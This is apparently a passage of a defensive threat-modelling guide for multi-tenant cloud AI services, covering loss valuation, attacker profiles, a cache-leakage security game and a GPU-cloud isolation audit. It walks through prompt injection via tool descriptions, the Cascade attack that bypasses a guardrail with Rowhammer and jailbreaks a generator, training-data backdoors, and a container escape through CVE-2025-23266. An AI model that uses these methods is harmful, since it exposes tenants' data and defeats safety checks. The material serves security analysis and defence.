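Guidance written for AI offers less help with assigning value. According to Huwyler, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves users to choose their own method, and the AI threat landscape from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes threats but doesn't provide a procedure. STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE to machine-learning assets, identifies threats to each asset. Huwyler's own taxonomy helps more, because it links nine kinds of AI threat to five categories of loss (confidentiality, integrity,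 availability, legal and reputation) that an organisation can then estimate in money. But it measures the exposure of the organisation using the AI, which Huwyler distinguishes from the harm to society that the EU's AI Act addresses.

Applied to the monitoring key, the frameworks give quite different answers:

| Framework | What the analyst gets | Result for the monitoring key |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's FIPS 199 | A level for each of three properties | High for confidentiality, with one hospital firm or 100 |
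| ISO/IEC 27005 | Risks to one organisation | A supporting asset of the provider |
| Crown jewels analysis, from Kertzner and colleagues | A ranking by importance to a mission | Probably low, unless secrecy is an objective |
| FAIR, as Huwyler describes it | Loss in money | An amount that depends on whose losses count |
| STRIDE-AI | Threats to each asset | Information disclosure |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A process for managing risk | Depends on the method the provider picks |
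| ENISA's AI threat landscape | Descriptions of threats | A description of the threat |

A provider that wants a loss figure covering all its tenants has to collect the amounts from them itself. Tenants may not want to disclose exact sums, but the provider could ask each tenant to choose a range when the contract is signed.

### Valuing a key by what it opens

Once the losses are known, the value of a stepping stone follows from what it opens:

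V(a) = own value of a + the sum of p(a → b) × V(b) over every asset b that a opens

Here p(a → b) is the pass-through probability, the chance that an attacker who has compromised a goes on to compromise b. The quantitative version of Magerit contains nearly the same formula. In Magerit, a supporting asset accumulates the value of each asset that depends on it, multiplied by a "degree of dependency" between 0 and 1. The formula above treats that degree as a probability.

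The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the logs contain the text of prompts, and disclosure would cost the hospital firm $2 million, the reseller $0.5 million and the model developer $0.2 million. Someone who steals the monitoring key has a 0.3 probability of causing each loss, because the thief has to find the right logs and copy them before anyone revokes the key. The key's own value is close enough to zero to ignore:

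V(monitoring key) = 0.3 × $2,000,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 + 0.3 × $200,000 = $810,000

The result is only as reliable as the guessed probability of 0.3. A probability of 0.1 would give $270,000, and 0.5 would give $1.35 million. The ranking of assets often changes less than the dollar amounts. For example, the key is worth more than a full day of GPU time at the service's limit ($7,200) as long as the probability exceeds about 0.003.

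The pass-through probability also depends on the rest of the system. If the provider encrypted the logs with a second key, a thief would need both keys to read them. If a thief who has the monitoring key has a 10% chance of also getting the second key, the pass-through probability falls to 0.03 and the value of the monitoring key falls to $81,000. The second key then needs its own entry in the inventory.

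### Several routes to one loss

Suppose the monitoring key also opens a store of error reports, which contain the same hospital transcripts as the logs. The hospital firm can lose the secrecy of those transcripts only once. Adding 0.3 × $2 million for each route gives $1.2 million for that firm alone, which counts some of the loss twice.

Magerit combines two routes with probabilities a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), the chance that at least one works. Two routes at 0.3 give 0.51, so the hospital firm contributes $1.02 million to the key's value. Adding the probabilities instead would overstate the damage, especially when the routes are easy. Two routes at 0.8 would add up to 1.6 and give an expected damage of $3.2 million, although the firm can lose at most $2 million.

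This rule assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, which they may not. If the same software masks patients' details in the logs and the error reports, a flaw in it exposes both. The second route then adds nothing, and the right figure is $600,000.

Values are also inflated when two assets each give access to the other. Suppose the monitoring key gives an attacker access to an administrator's account half the time, the account gives access to the key half the time, and misuse of the account costs $2 million. The formula adds half of each asset's value to the other's, so it values the account at $2.67 million. To avoid this, the analyst can start from each final loss, estimate the chance that an attacker who holds the asset can cause that loss by any route, and count the loss only once.

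For the same reason, the value column has no meaningful total. The tenants' $2.7 million and the key's $810,000 describe the same losses, so adding them to get $3.51 million counts those losses twice. The values of stepping stones, such as the key, are for ranking what to protect.

### One shared key or many

The $810,000 figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the tenants' losses would occur together. All three tenants' prompts are in the same logs in the same format, so a thief who can read one tenant's prompts can probably read everyone's. In that case, theft of the monitoring key has a 30% chance of costing $2.7 million and a 70% chance of costing nothing. If the losses were independent, the average would be the same, but the chance of losing the full $2.7 million would be only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

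The provider could replace the shared key with three, one for each tenant's logs. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting any given key, shared or separate. The shared key's expected loss is 10% of $810,000, or $81,000. The three separate keys have expected losses of $60,000, $15,000 and $6,000, which add up to the same total. Separate keys reduce the largest loss from one theft from $2.7 million to $2 million, but they raise the chance that a thief gets at least one key from 10% to 27% if the thefts are independent.

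The largest loss doesn't fall far in this case because the hospital firm accounts for most of the total. With many tenants of similar size, the effect is much greater. The table below assumes 100 tenants that would each lose $0.5 million, with the same probabilities as before:

| | One shared key | 100 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Largest loss from one theft | $50 million | $0.5 million |
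| Chance of no loss at all | 97% | About 5% |
| Chance of losing $5 million or more | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

With separate keys, the provider will almost certainly suffer some losses, typically about three, and can plan for them. It will most likely suffer none with the shared key, but has a 3% chance of losing $50 million at once.

These benefits depend on storing the keys separately. If one administrator's laptop holds all 100, an attacker who compromises it gets every key, as if there were only one. A provider that finds 100 keys tedious to manage may also buy a tool that stores them all behind one login, which then needs its own entry in the asset list.

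A tenant should ask whether it shares a key with other tenants, even though its own chance of losing $0.5 million is 3% either way. If all 100 tenants share a key, they could all lose that amount at once, and a provider facing $50 million in claims may be unable to pay compensation or keep the service running.

The provider's own figure depends on its contracts. If its contracts with the original three tenants limited its liability to $50,000 per tenant, its expected loss after a theft of the shared key would be 0.3 × $150,000, or $45,000. That is one eighteenth of the key's value when the tenants' losses count in full. A provider that used the lower figure could reasonably decide that separate keys weren't worth the trouble. Its threat model should record both figures, and a tenant negotiating a contract can ask which one the provider used.

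## Stating what the attacker can do

The calculation for the monitoring key assumed that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the key and, with it, a 30% chance of causing each loss. Both numbers are guesses, and nobody can improve either without deciding who the attacker is. An API customer would have to steal the key, while an employee who uses it every day already has it and knows where the transcripts are.

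"An attacker" is too vague to settle such questions. If a team imagines someone who can do anything, every asset looks equally exposed and the ranking is useless. If it imagines a stranger on the internet, it overlooks its own staff. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, asks for the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, the range of attackers from novices upwards, and the intentions under consideration. For a cloud AI service, five fields cover this:

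- position: where the attacker stands in relation to the trust boundaries
- access: what the attacker can read, write or withhold from there
- knowledge: what the attacker knows about the model, the software and the victim
- budget: money, time, people, accounts and permitted requests
- goal: which asset the attacker wants, and what for

Position and access need separate fields because two people in the same position can have different access. For example, two engineers may both work at the provider, but only one of them has the monitoring key.

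### Six attackers

| Attacker | Position | Access | Knowledge | Budget | A possible goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Outside, at the gateway | Its own requests, answers, response times and bills | Public documentation; the engine's code, if open source | Token prices and rate limits, over all its accounts | Learn whether another tenant sent a certain text |
| Co-tenant running code | On the victim's server or GPU | Its own container or virtual machine, and the hardware it shares | The type of hardware and software | Rent, plus the cost of landing next to the victim | Read or corrupt a neighbour's memory |
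| Reseller | Between the provider and the reseller's customers | Everything those customers send and receive | Who they are and what they ask | A large, legitimate quota | Pass off a cheap model as an expensive one |
| Component supplier | Upstream, before deployment | The code or weights it delivers, perhaps nothing afterwards | Its own component, but not always who installs it | Months of preparation | Plant a change that takes effect later |
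| Provider employee | Inside | Whatever the job requires, such as the monitoring key | The architecture and the defences | Little money, plenty of time | Sell transcripts |
| Agent swarm | Any of the above, most easily many API accounts | The same as a person in that position | Anything public | Computing power and accounts | Whatever its operator wants |

The API customer and the co-tenant running code are both co-tenant attackers, meaning ordinary customers of the same service as the victim. Only the one running code can try attacks on shared memory or processor caches. In the example service, tenants officially can't run code on the cluster. The model developer comes closest to doing so, because it uploads a model. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) put a malicious software package into a published model, and the package sent users' queries to an outside server. If the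 provider loads uploaded models in a format that can include code, the developer belongs in the table's second row.

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents working together with little human direction. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists starting more copies among the ways such agents could improve their capabilities, so headcount doesn't limit a swarm the way it limits a criminal gang. Threat modellers should state a swarm's budget in computing power, accounts and rate limits. A swarm lets an attacker try more things, and faster, from a given position, but even with a thousand API keys it has only an API customer's access until one of its agents breaks in somewhere.

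### Nine capabilities over one asset

"Read" and "write" are too coarse for the access field. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define a capability as a specific degree of control or visibility over one asset. They divide reading into four capabilities and writing into another four, and leave withholding as one. A flaw that gives an attacker a strong capability usually gives some weaker ones too:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | What it also gives |
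|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use or effects | Nothing further |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Nothing further |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part, without constraint | Every other capability except monitor; withholding is by deletion |
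| Make limited changes | Change only part of it, or only in certain ways | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the asset | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using it | Nothing further |

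The power to make arbitrary changes includes inspection, which looks odd because an attacker who can overwrite a file may be unable to read it. The Intel researchers deliberately chose conservative rules, so that an analyst starts with too many capabilities and removes those that don't apply. No other capability includes monitoring. This makes sense for stolen copies, because someone with a copy of a model's weights can read every number in it without learning how often customers use the model.

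In the example service, an employee with the monitoring key can inspect the logs. An API customer can inspect the KV cache indirectly by timing responses. A tenant who uses delays to tell when the base model is busy is only monitoring the model.

Prompt injection through tool descriptions shows why "contribute" deserves its own name. A language model that can use tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, receives a description of each tool in its prompt. Suppose an attacker controls one of these descriptions:

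1. The attacker can make arbitrary changes to the description.
2. The attacker has no capability over the user's question and can't even see it.
3. The software joins the description and the question into one prompt, so the attacker can contribute to the whole prompt.
4. The model reads the attacker's instructions together with the question and may follow them.

A threat model that covers only who can read or edit the user's question would omit an attacker who plants instructions elsewhere in the model's input. The attacker may also gain more access during the attack. If the planted instructions get the model to pass the question to the attacker's own tool, an attacker who could read nothing at first can then read the question.

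Timing attacks can likewise extend what an attacker can do. If a model's running time depends on its architecture, an attacker who measures that time can work out the architecture and so indirectly inspect the model. Software that always takes the same time to run makes these measurements useless.

The nine capabilities give specialists in different fields shared terms for recording what a flaw lets an attacker do. A hardware engineer who finds a way to disturb memory can record "transient changes to the weights during inference" without knowing any attacks on AI. Someone who knows those attacks can later match the entry to one of them.

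### Classes of knowledge and resources

The capabilities describe what control an attacker has over an asset, but not what the attacker knows or what resources the attacker has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses it as any customer would. A gray-box attacker is in between and may know the architecture but not the weights, for example. White-box attacks assume a great deal of knowledge, but they are useful for testing a defence against the worst case.

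A single label such as "white-box" or "black-box" can mislead about what an attacker knows of a cloud service. If the provider's base model has public weights, an API customer can download and study it, and so have white-box knowledge of the model but black-box knowledge of the cluster. An attacker's knowledge can also improve over time, because one who extracts a model through its answers can then use white-box methods against it.

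For models that classify or predict, NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test-time inputs and the source code; the ability to send queries; and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction, meaning that the attacker can't choose the labels on training examples. For generative models, the taxonomy also covers control of outside resources, such as a web page that the model reads. To the usual goals of breaching privacy, integrity and availability, it adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

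NIST's taxonomy helps a team choose which attacks on a model to test. It leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional security catalogues, so it doesn't cover a tenant who reads another tenant's memory or an employee who has the monitoring key. NIST posted a corrected version in April 2025 and noted another error that June, but the notes describe only small fixes and no change of method.

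RAND (2024), an American research organisation, classified attackers by resources in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) compare an operation to the work of a team of a certain size:

| Level | Comparable team | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | None |
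| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools and servers, but no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months for the team | $1 million for the team | Major infrastructure for the team; access for the insider |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

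RAND matched each level of attacker with a level of security meant to stop it, so the scale helps in deciding how much protection is needed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five definitions unchanged when it extended the method from model weights to the know-how behind them. The experts consulted for that paper judged some routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed credentials, faulty configuration and deceiving staff. A thief might therefore need very little skill to get the monitoring key.

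A single scale has to simplify, as RAND acknowledges, and the insider fits it worst. OC3 includes both a disgruntled employee with no money and a criminal syndicate with a million dollars, because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A provider that spends its whole OC3 budget on keeping outsiders out could still lose its logs to an insider who monitors them.

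RAND's estimates of what each level can do also refer to a single operation, but a public API attracts many. If 100 amateurs each had a 1% chance of success and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. The estimates concern the theft of model weights from an average technology company, so they don't apply directly to a tenant trying to read another tenant's prompts.

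AI has changed what an attacker with a small budget can do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges. AI chatbots gave them no statistically significant help, and they almost never solved the harder challenges, even when given eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of security.

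That is 2% of an OC1 budget. Nobody was defending the targets, so the result doesn't show that a novice can match ten professionals attacking a well-monitored service. But RAND's levels depend on what an operation can do, whoever runs it. An analyst should therefore classify a novice and the novice's agents by what they can do together, and date the judgement. Anthropic similarly scores the risk from people who misuse its models, giving up to 35 points for factors such as intent and technical skill, and up to 35 more for what the model and the interface make possible.

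### A game with two worlds

None of these classifications can establish whether one tenant is really isolated from another. For that, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, use a security game, a precise contest between an attacker and a service. Theirs concerns the shared KV cache, and in its simplest form it goes like this:

1. In the "hit world", the victim sends a secret text and the service caches it. In the "miss world", the victim sends a different text of the same length that nobody else uses. Everything else is the same.
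2. The attacker doesn't know which world it is in. It sends requests of its own and records everything that comes back: the answers, the time each piece arrives, error codes, usage figures and bills.
3. The attacker says whether the secret text was in the cache.

The attacker's score, called its advantage, is the probability that it says "yes" when the answer is yes minus the probability that it says "yes" when the answer is no. An attacker that says "yes" 60% of the time when the answer is yes and 55% of the time when it is no has an advantage of 0.05. An attacker that always says "yes" has an advantage of zero.

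The rate budget, β, limits how much the attacker can send. In any period of length t, all the attacker's accounts together may send at most a fixed burst plus r × t requests, where r is the permitted rate. Similar limits apply to input tokens and to the number of requests in progress at once. Sun and Xiao assume that the attacker knows the candidate text and the engine's configuration but cannot see any of the other tenants' traffic.

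The permitted leakage is ε. A service is (β, ε)-secure if no group of accounts within the budget β can distinguish the two worlds with an advantage above ε. Equivalently, the total variation distance between what any such group observes in the two worlds must be at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event the attacker could observe, and it equals the advantage of the best possible guessing rule. The limit must hold for every traffic pattern, including when the service is otherwise idle, because an attacker can wait for a quiet hour.

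With ε = 0, the definition becomes noninterference, which means that whether or not the victim sent the secret text, everything other tenants can observe from then on has exactly the same probabilities. Delaying only the answer to the request that hit the cache isn't enough, because requests queued behind it also finish earlier.

An advantage is hard to interpret until it becomes a chance of guessing a secret. Suppose an attacker knows the hospital firm's standard opening text except for one segment, which is one of 100 equally likely drug names, padded to the same length. Sun and Xiao prove that the chance of guessing correctly is at most

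p + (1 − p) × T, where T = 2dε

Here p is the probability of the most likely candidate before the attack, and d is the number of segments that differ. The factor of 2 appears because the proof compares two candidates through random text. Replacing one drug name with random text changes what the attacker sees by at most ε, and replacing the random text with the other name changes it by at most ε again.

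With one differing segment and ε = 0.05:

T = 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.10

chance of a correct guess ≤ 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109

With 100 candidate drug names and leakage of ε = 0.05, the attacker would be wrong at least 89% of the time, but could be almost 11 times as likely to be right as someone guessing blindly. With only two candidates, the same leakage would raise the attacker's maximum chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 55%. A provider therefore can't call ε = 0.05 small without knowing how many candidates there are. To keep the maximum at 2% with 100 drug names, it would need an ε of about 0.005.

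If three segments differed and each leaked up to 0.05, T would be 0.30 and the limit would rise to 0.307. The full (β, ε) definition is stricter than a limit on each segment, because it replaces all at once the text the victim shares with other accounts. Under that definition, T is 2ε no matter how many segments differ, so the limit would stay at 0.109.

The bound holds only if the candidates are equally long and differ only in whole cache blocks, and if the service uses the content of prompts only to look them up in the cache. It would not cover a service that also chose a server based on a prompt's content. The bound also covers only one cache epoch, which lasts until text sent during it can no longer be in the cache. If the hospital firm used the same secret in later epochs, the leakage could add up, and at T = 0.10 the bound would rule out nothing after ten epochs.

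### Common errors

Attacks on shared hardware require the attacker's workload to be on the victim's machine. A threat model should state how the attacker gets it there, how they recognise the right machine and what the search costs, rather than assume that they succeed. Suppose a GPU cloud placed each new workload at random on one of 100 servers, and each attempt cost $3 for an hour of GPU time. Finding the victim's server would take 100 attempts on average and cost $300, well within an OC1 budget. If the GPU cloud rented out only whole servers, the attacker could not share the victim's server on any budget.

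API customers face a similar problem, because the victim's text may be in the cache of another copy of the model. If a router spreads requests evenly over N copies, one probe reaches the right copy with probability 1/N. Sun and Xiao give the chance that at least one of i probes reaches it as 1 − (1 − 1/N)^i. If all 10 of the example service's GPUs ran separate copies of the base model, one probe would have a 10% chance and ten probes would have a 65% chance.

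Analysts also tend to assume that an attacker has only one account. One of Sun and Xiao's attacks needs 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. Suppose a provider allows each account 600 requests a minute and enforces the limit every second, so that an account can send 10 requests at once. The attack would seem impossible in a test with one account, but six accounts could carry it out repeatedly. For this reason, β applies to all of an attacker's accounts together. Sun and Xiao also assume that the provider may be unable to link these accounts. A defence that hides a cache hit only from the account that caused it fails if the attacker watches from another account.

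One account can also represent many people, as the reseller's does. Sun and Xiao report that some relays in live use, which pass on requests for others, merge their clients' identities. The (β, ε) definition compares accounts, so its guarantee does not cover two customers of the same reseller.

The requirements listed for a published attack tend to be the least an attacker needs, and a real attacker may be able to do more. Researchers get credit for showing that an attack works with less, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that variants with weaker requirements appear as new attacks. Their own entries record the minimum requirements. For a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and later make limited changes to the model's inputs. An outsider who can only contribute examples has to make them look harmless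 in case someone reviews them. An attacker who has compromised the software that modifies training data just before use doesn't need to disguise the changes, because the modified copies are rarely stored or checked. A defence that looks for suspicious examples in the stored data would stop only the outsider.

### Reading the assumptions in *Cascade*

*Cascade* is a good paper to practise on because its assumptions are spread throughout the text. Banerjee and colleagues attack a pipeline with three models. A query enhancer rewrites the user's prompt, a guardrail blocks harmful requests, and a generator writes the answer. The attacker crashes the enhancer, corrupts the guardrail's copy of the prompt in memory, and sends the generator a prompt designed to defeat its safety training. To corrupt the memory, the attacker can use Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring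 rows of memory.

The stated threat model and the rest of the paper fill in the five fields:

| Field | What *Cascade* assumes | What to ask about the example service |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The attacker's workload shares physical hardware with the pipeline | Can any outsider run code on these servers? |
| Access | The public interface and the attacker's own workloads, but no administrator's rights and no physical access | Do tenants share memory modules? |
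| Knowledge | The pipeline's architecture, and where the prompt sits in the guardrail's input | Has the provider published either? |
| Budget | About two hours on four GPUs to prepare each prompt | What would the shared position and the bit flips cost? |
| Goal | A harmful answer | Which tenant would that hurt? |

At $3 per GPU-hour, preparing a prompt would cost about $25. An analyst can price only this part of the budget from the paper's figures. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work for the shared position.

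Other assumptions appear only in the description of the attack. The enhancer must have an unpatched flaw, and the pipeline must keep running without it after a crash, like the gateway that fails open when its scheduler is down. The guardrail and the generator must keep separate copies of the prompt, so that corrupting one leaves the other intact. The attacker prepares the final prompt on a model with available weights and assumes the prompt will also work against the target. The probabilities of a successful bit flip, 97.3% and 99.3%, come from other papers. The higher one appears to come from research on a hardware trojan, a malicious change built into a component. An attacker would normally need a supplier's access to plant one, which the threat model doesn't include.

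The paper also defines three general classes of attacker, but its own attacker doesn't fit any of them neatly, so a threat model that gave only the class label would misstate the attacker's access. Unlike the remote attacker, this one knows the pipeline's structure. Unlike the privileged attacker, it starts without control of any part of the pipeline. It also never touches the machine, so it can't attach devices as the hardware attacker can.

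For the example service, most of this depends on the position field. An attacker would need either a model file that can run code or a GPU cloud that places other customers' workloads on the same servers. The provider can check for itself how it loads models, but it has to ask the GPU cloud whether customers share servers.

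## Checking isolation on shared machines, networks and GPUs

If the GPU cloud replies that its customers share servers, the provider needs to know what isolates them from each other. From the top down, the layers to check are the cluster's control plane, the container, the virtual machine, the network between servers, the network card and the GPU's memory. Strong isolation at one layer doesn't help if an attacker can bypass it through another.

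The example provider can run many of the checks itself, because it rents machines from the GPU cloud and can inspect them from inside. The hospital firm can only send prompts, so it has to ask for the results. The tester should use two test tenants and try to reach one from the other, which keeps real customers' data out of the test.

### An audit of 25 GPU clouds

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, ran tests of this kind on 32 clusters from 25 providers (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). The auditors rented or borrowed each cluster as an ordinary customer would. They compared its software with the oldest versions free of known flaws and looked for configuration errors. They also interviewed providers and their customers about parts that a tenant can't see. Where something looked weak, they sometimes built a working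 demonstration, writing most of the code by hand or with open-weight AI models.

The auditors used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. The results therefore show how well providers maintain their systems, but are little help in judging the risk from an attacker who has found a new flaw. The article doesn't name the providers with the serious faults, and it gives examples instead of a failure rate for each check, so the "most" in its title is hard to verify. SemiAnalysis also sells analysis of this market and benefits if its ratings look necessary. Still, the auditors either verified each fix or got written confirmation from the provider, so the faults were probably real.

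Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, such as one unpatched program, immediately exposes one tenant to another. This test is also useful in threat modelling, where the analyst can assume that each barrier in turn has failed and ask what the attacker would face next.

### The control plane

Tenants who share a control plane may learn about each other from it, and an attacker who takes it over can run code anywhere in the cluster.

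One provider in the audit used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like a Kubernetes cluster of its own. An operator can give every tenant its own worker nodes ("private nodes") or run all tenants' containers on a common pool ("shared nodes"). This provider chose shared nodes, although vCluster's documentation advises against them for tenants who need strong isolation. From inside one test tenant, the auditors found these faults:

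1. They could see other tenants' namespace names, the labels on nodes and details of the physical machines.
2. Machines passed between tenants without a fresh installation.
3. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date.
4. The provider had not correctly enforced the network rule that blocks any traffic nobody has expressly allowed.
5. Anyone on the internet could contact the kubelet, the management agent that runs on each node.

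Together, the faults gave an attacker three possible ways to run code in another tenant's workloads. The auditors built a demonstration of one of them in an afternoon. The provider set up a second test tenant for them, and they ran code in it from their first test tenant. Over the following months the provider fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

Another tenant on this infrastructure was a prominent inference provider that sold tokens to the public. It was in the same position as the example service, and its customers had no way of knowing about the GPU cloud's faults. Nanos and colleagues point out that an attacker there might also change the answers. A coding agent that runs commands without asking its user could then run the attacker's commands on the user's own computer. They demonstrated code execution only against their own test tenant,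 so this last step is inferred from the design.

vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains that giving each tenant a separate control plane doesn't stop a container escape on a node that two tenants share. It recommends private nodes on separate networks. vCluster sells products that set these up, but the technical point doesn't depend on its sales pitch.

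To check this layer, a tester can try to list all Kubernetes namespaces and nodes from inside a test tenant. Any that belong to someone else are a fault. The tester can then try to connect to a container in the second test tenant, and to a kubelet from outside the cluster. The provider should also confirm that the cluster rejects containers configured to have administrator powers over the node. Hugging Face lacked this rule on a cluster that AI agents took over in July 2026.

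### The monitoring key

The audit found a real counterpart to the invented monitoring key. One provider gave each tenant a Grafana dashboard, which displays measurements from a database called Prometheus. The auditors' dashboard showed another tenant's machine by mistake. After reporting this, they found that the dashboard connected to the database with a key that gave access to every tenant's logs and measurements, so only the display kept tenants apart. Those tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

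The auditors report seeing how busy each GPU was, how full the file systems were, the names of projects and containers, the number of requests to language models, and the time to the first token of each answer. They could also see the customers of resellers. They don't list the text of prompts, so a key like this one would be worth less than the $810,000 in the example, where the logs do contain prompts. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' terms, the key let the auditors inspect the logs but only monitor the models. An attacker who wants a particular bank's data would still learn from the names where to look.

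A tester can take the credential behind one test tenant's dashboard and use it to query the database directly for a second test tenant's records. Looking at the dashboard alone would not reveal whether the credential can read other tenants' records. If the query returns the second tenant's records, the provider should make the database enforce the separation, or give each tenant a key that can read only its own records.

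### Containers

Besides the kernel, containers on one server often share helper programs that have full control of the server. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs, includes such programs. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

When a server starts a container, the toolkit first runs a small program called a hook, with root (administrator) privileges on the host. The hook inherited settings from the container image, which the customer supplies, and one of these settings can make a program load an extra code library. A malicious customer could therefore put a library in the image and have the hook load it, which would run the customer's code as root on the host before the container started. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's list of possible effects: privilege escalation, data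 tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

Nobody had enforced the trust boundary, so a privileged program accepted instructions from a file that an untrusted tenant had written. An analyst who drew the data flow from the tenant's image to the hook and applied STRIDE to it would have had a fair chance of asking what settings the tenant could put in the image. NVIDIA's fix stops those settings from reaching the hook.

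The flaw affects versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. According to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025), it also affects versions up to 25.3.0 of GPU Operator, the software that manages GPUs in many Kubernetes clusters. In the 2026 audit, Nanos and colleagues still found vulnerable versions at several providers. Their test image contained a harmless library that recorded whether the hook had loaded it. A recorded load is stronger evidence than a version number because it shows the faulty behaviour on the machine itself.

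A version check is quicker and covers more flaws, but providers have to repeat it. One poorly rated provider ran version 29.1.3 of Docker, a common container system, although version 29.5.1 had fixed a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Microsoft's Azure had a good rating and passed the checks on its container software, but it ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. Only a handful of the providers followed security bulletins automatically, and most of the rest patched monthly or less often.

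### Virtual machines

At several providers, the auditors' test image escaped its container and got root on a virtual machine, not the physical server. An attacker with that access controls the virtual machine's kernel, but would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or a route through the network to reach a tenant on another virtual machine.

The auditors did not try to break out of the virtual machine. Their tests therefore show that CVE-2025-23266 alone was not enough to reach other tenants, but not how hard it would have been to escape the virtual machine too. Elsewhere in the article, Nanos and colleagues report breakouts from virtual machines but give no details. They rate virtual machines as less risky than containers, but still a bad design if nothing else separates the tenants.

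The protection also depends on who shares the virtual machine. If a provider runs ten tenants' containers inside one virtual machine, an escape from any container exposes the other nine tenants. The provider can still truthfully say that "every container runs in a virtual machine", so a tenant should ask whether any virtual machine ever holds more than one tenant's work. The tenant also has to ask for the hypervisor's version and patch dates, because it can't see the hypervisor from inside the virtual machine.

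### The network between servers

GPU servers usually connect to two networks. An ordinary one links them to the internet, and a faster one, often InfiniBand, carries data between GPUs working on the same job. Several tenants' servers may share the same InfiniBand switches. Partition keys control which devices can communicate with each other, and other keys protect the network's configuration and central directory.

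One provider created a partition for SemiAnalysis's cluster but left the default partition active and had not properly set the key that protects the directory. A standard diagnostic tool then listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The auditors stopped there, so they did not establish what a tenant could have done to those machines. The test appears to date from November 2025, before the main audit. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or soften the sentence about the endpoints, and said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of the year.

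At another provider, the test cluster belonged to its own partition and also to the default one, which contained every node on the network. The auditors could find 80 nodes but couldn't exchange test messages between their own four. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before it finished setting them up. It also confirmed that one of its keys gave root access to every host in the cluster, so that key would need an entry in the asset list.

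The check takes minutes. From a test tenant, the tester lists every device on the fast network, then tries to contact machines outside the tenant on both networks. The list should contain only the tenant's own devices. A fault here also undermines dedicated servers, because they still use the shared switches. The software that runs the network needs patches too. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, which manages InfiniBand networks. An advisory from the Centre a week earlier covered two of NVIDIA's operating systems for switches.

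### Network cards and machines that change hands

Many GPU servers contain a BlueField card, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit. It has its own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use it to enforce firewall rules and keep tenants' networks separate without using the server's main processor.

By default, the card is configured to trust the administrator of its host server. This is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but a GPU cloud that rents out whole servers usually makes the tenant the administrator, even though the card is meant to restrict what the tenant can do. A private link called RShim lets the administrator reach the card's processor and even install a new operating system on it. NVIDIA also offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes this link. In early checks at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one host where the link was open.

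An open link matters most when the machine passes to a new tenant. Providers often prepare a server for its next tenant by reinstalling the operating system on its disks. This does not reset the network card, which keeps its software on its own storage, so a previous tenant's changes to the card could remain. Nanos and colleagues argue this from the card's documented design and do not describe planting a change and finding it after reinstallation. The argument looks sound, and a provider could easily confirm it with a harmless marker on a card in its own lab.

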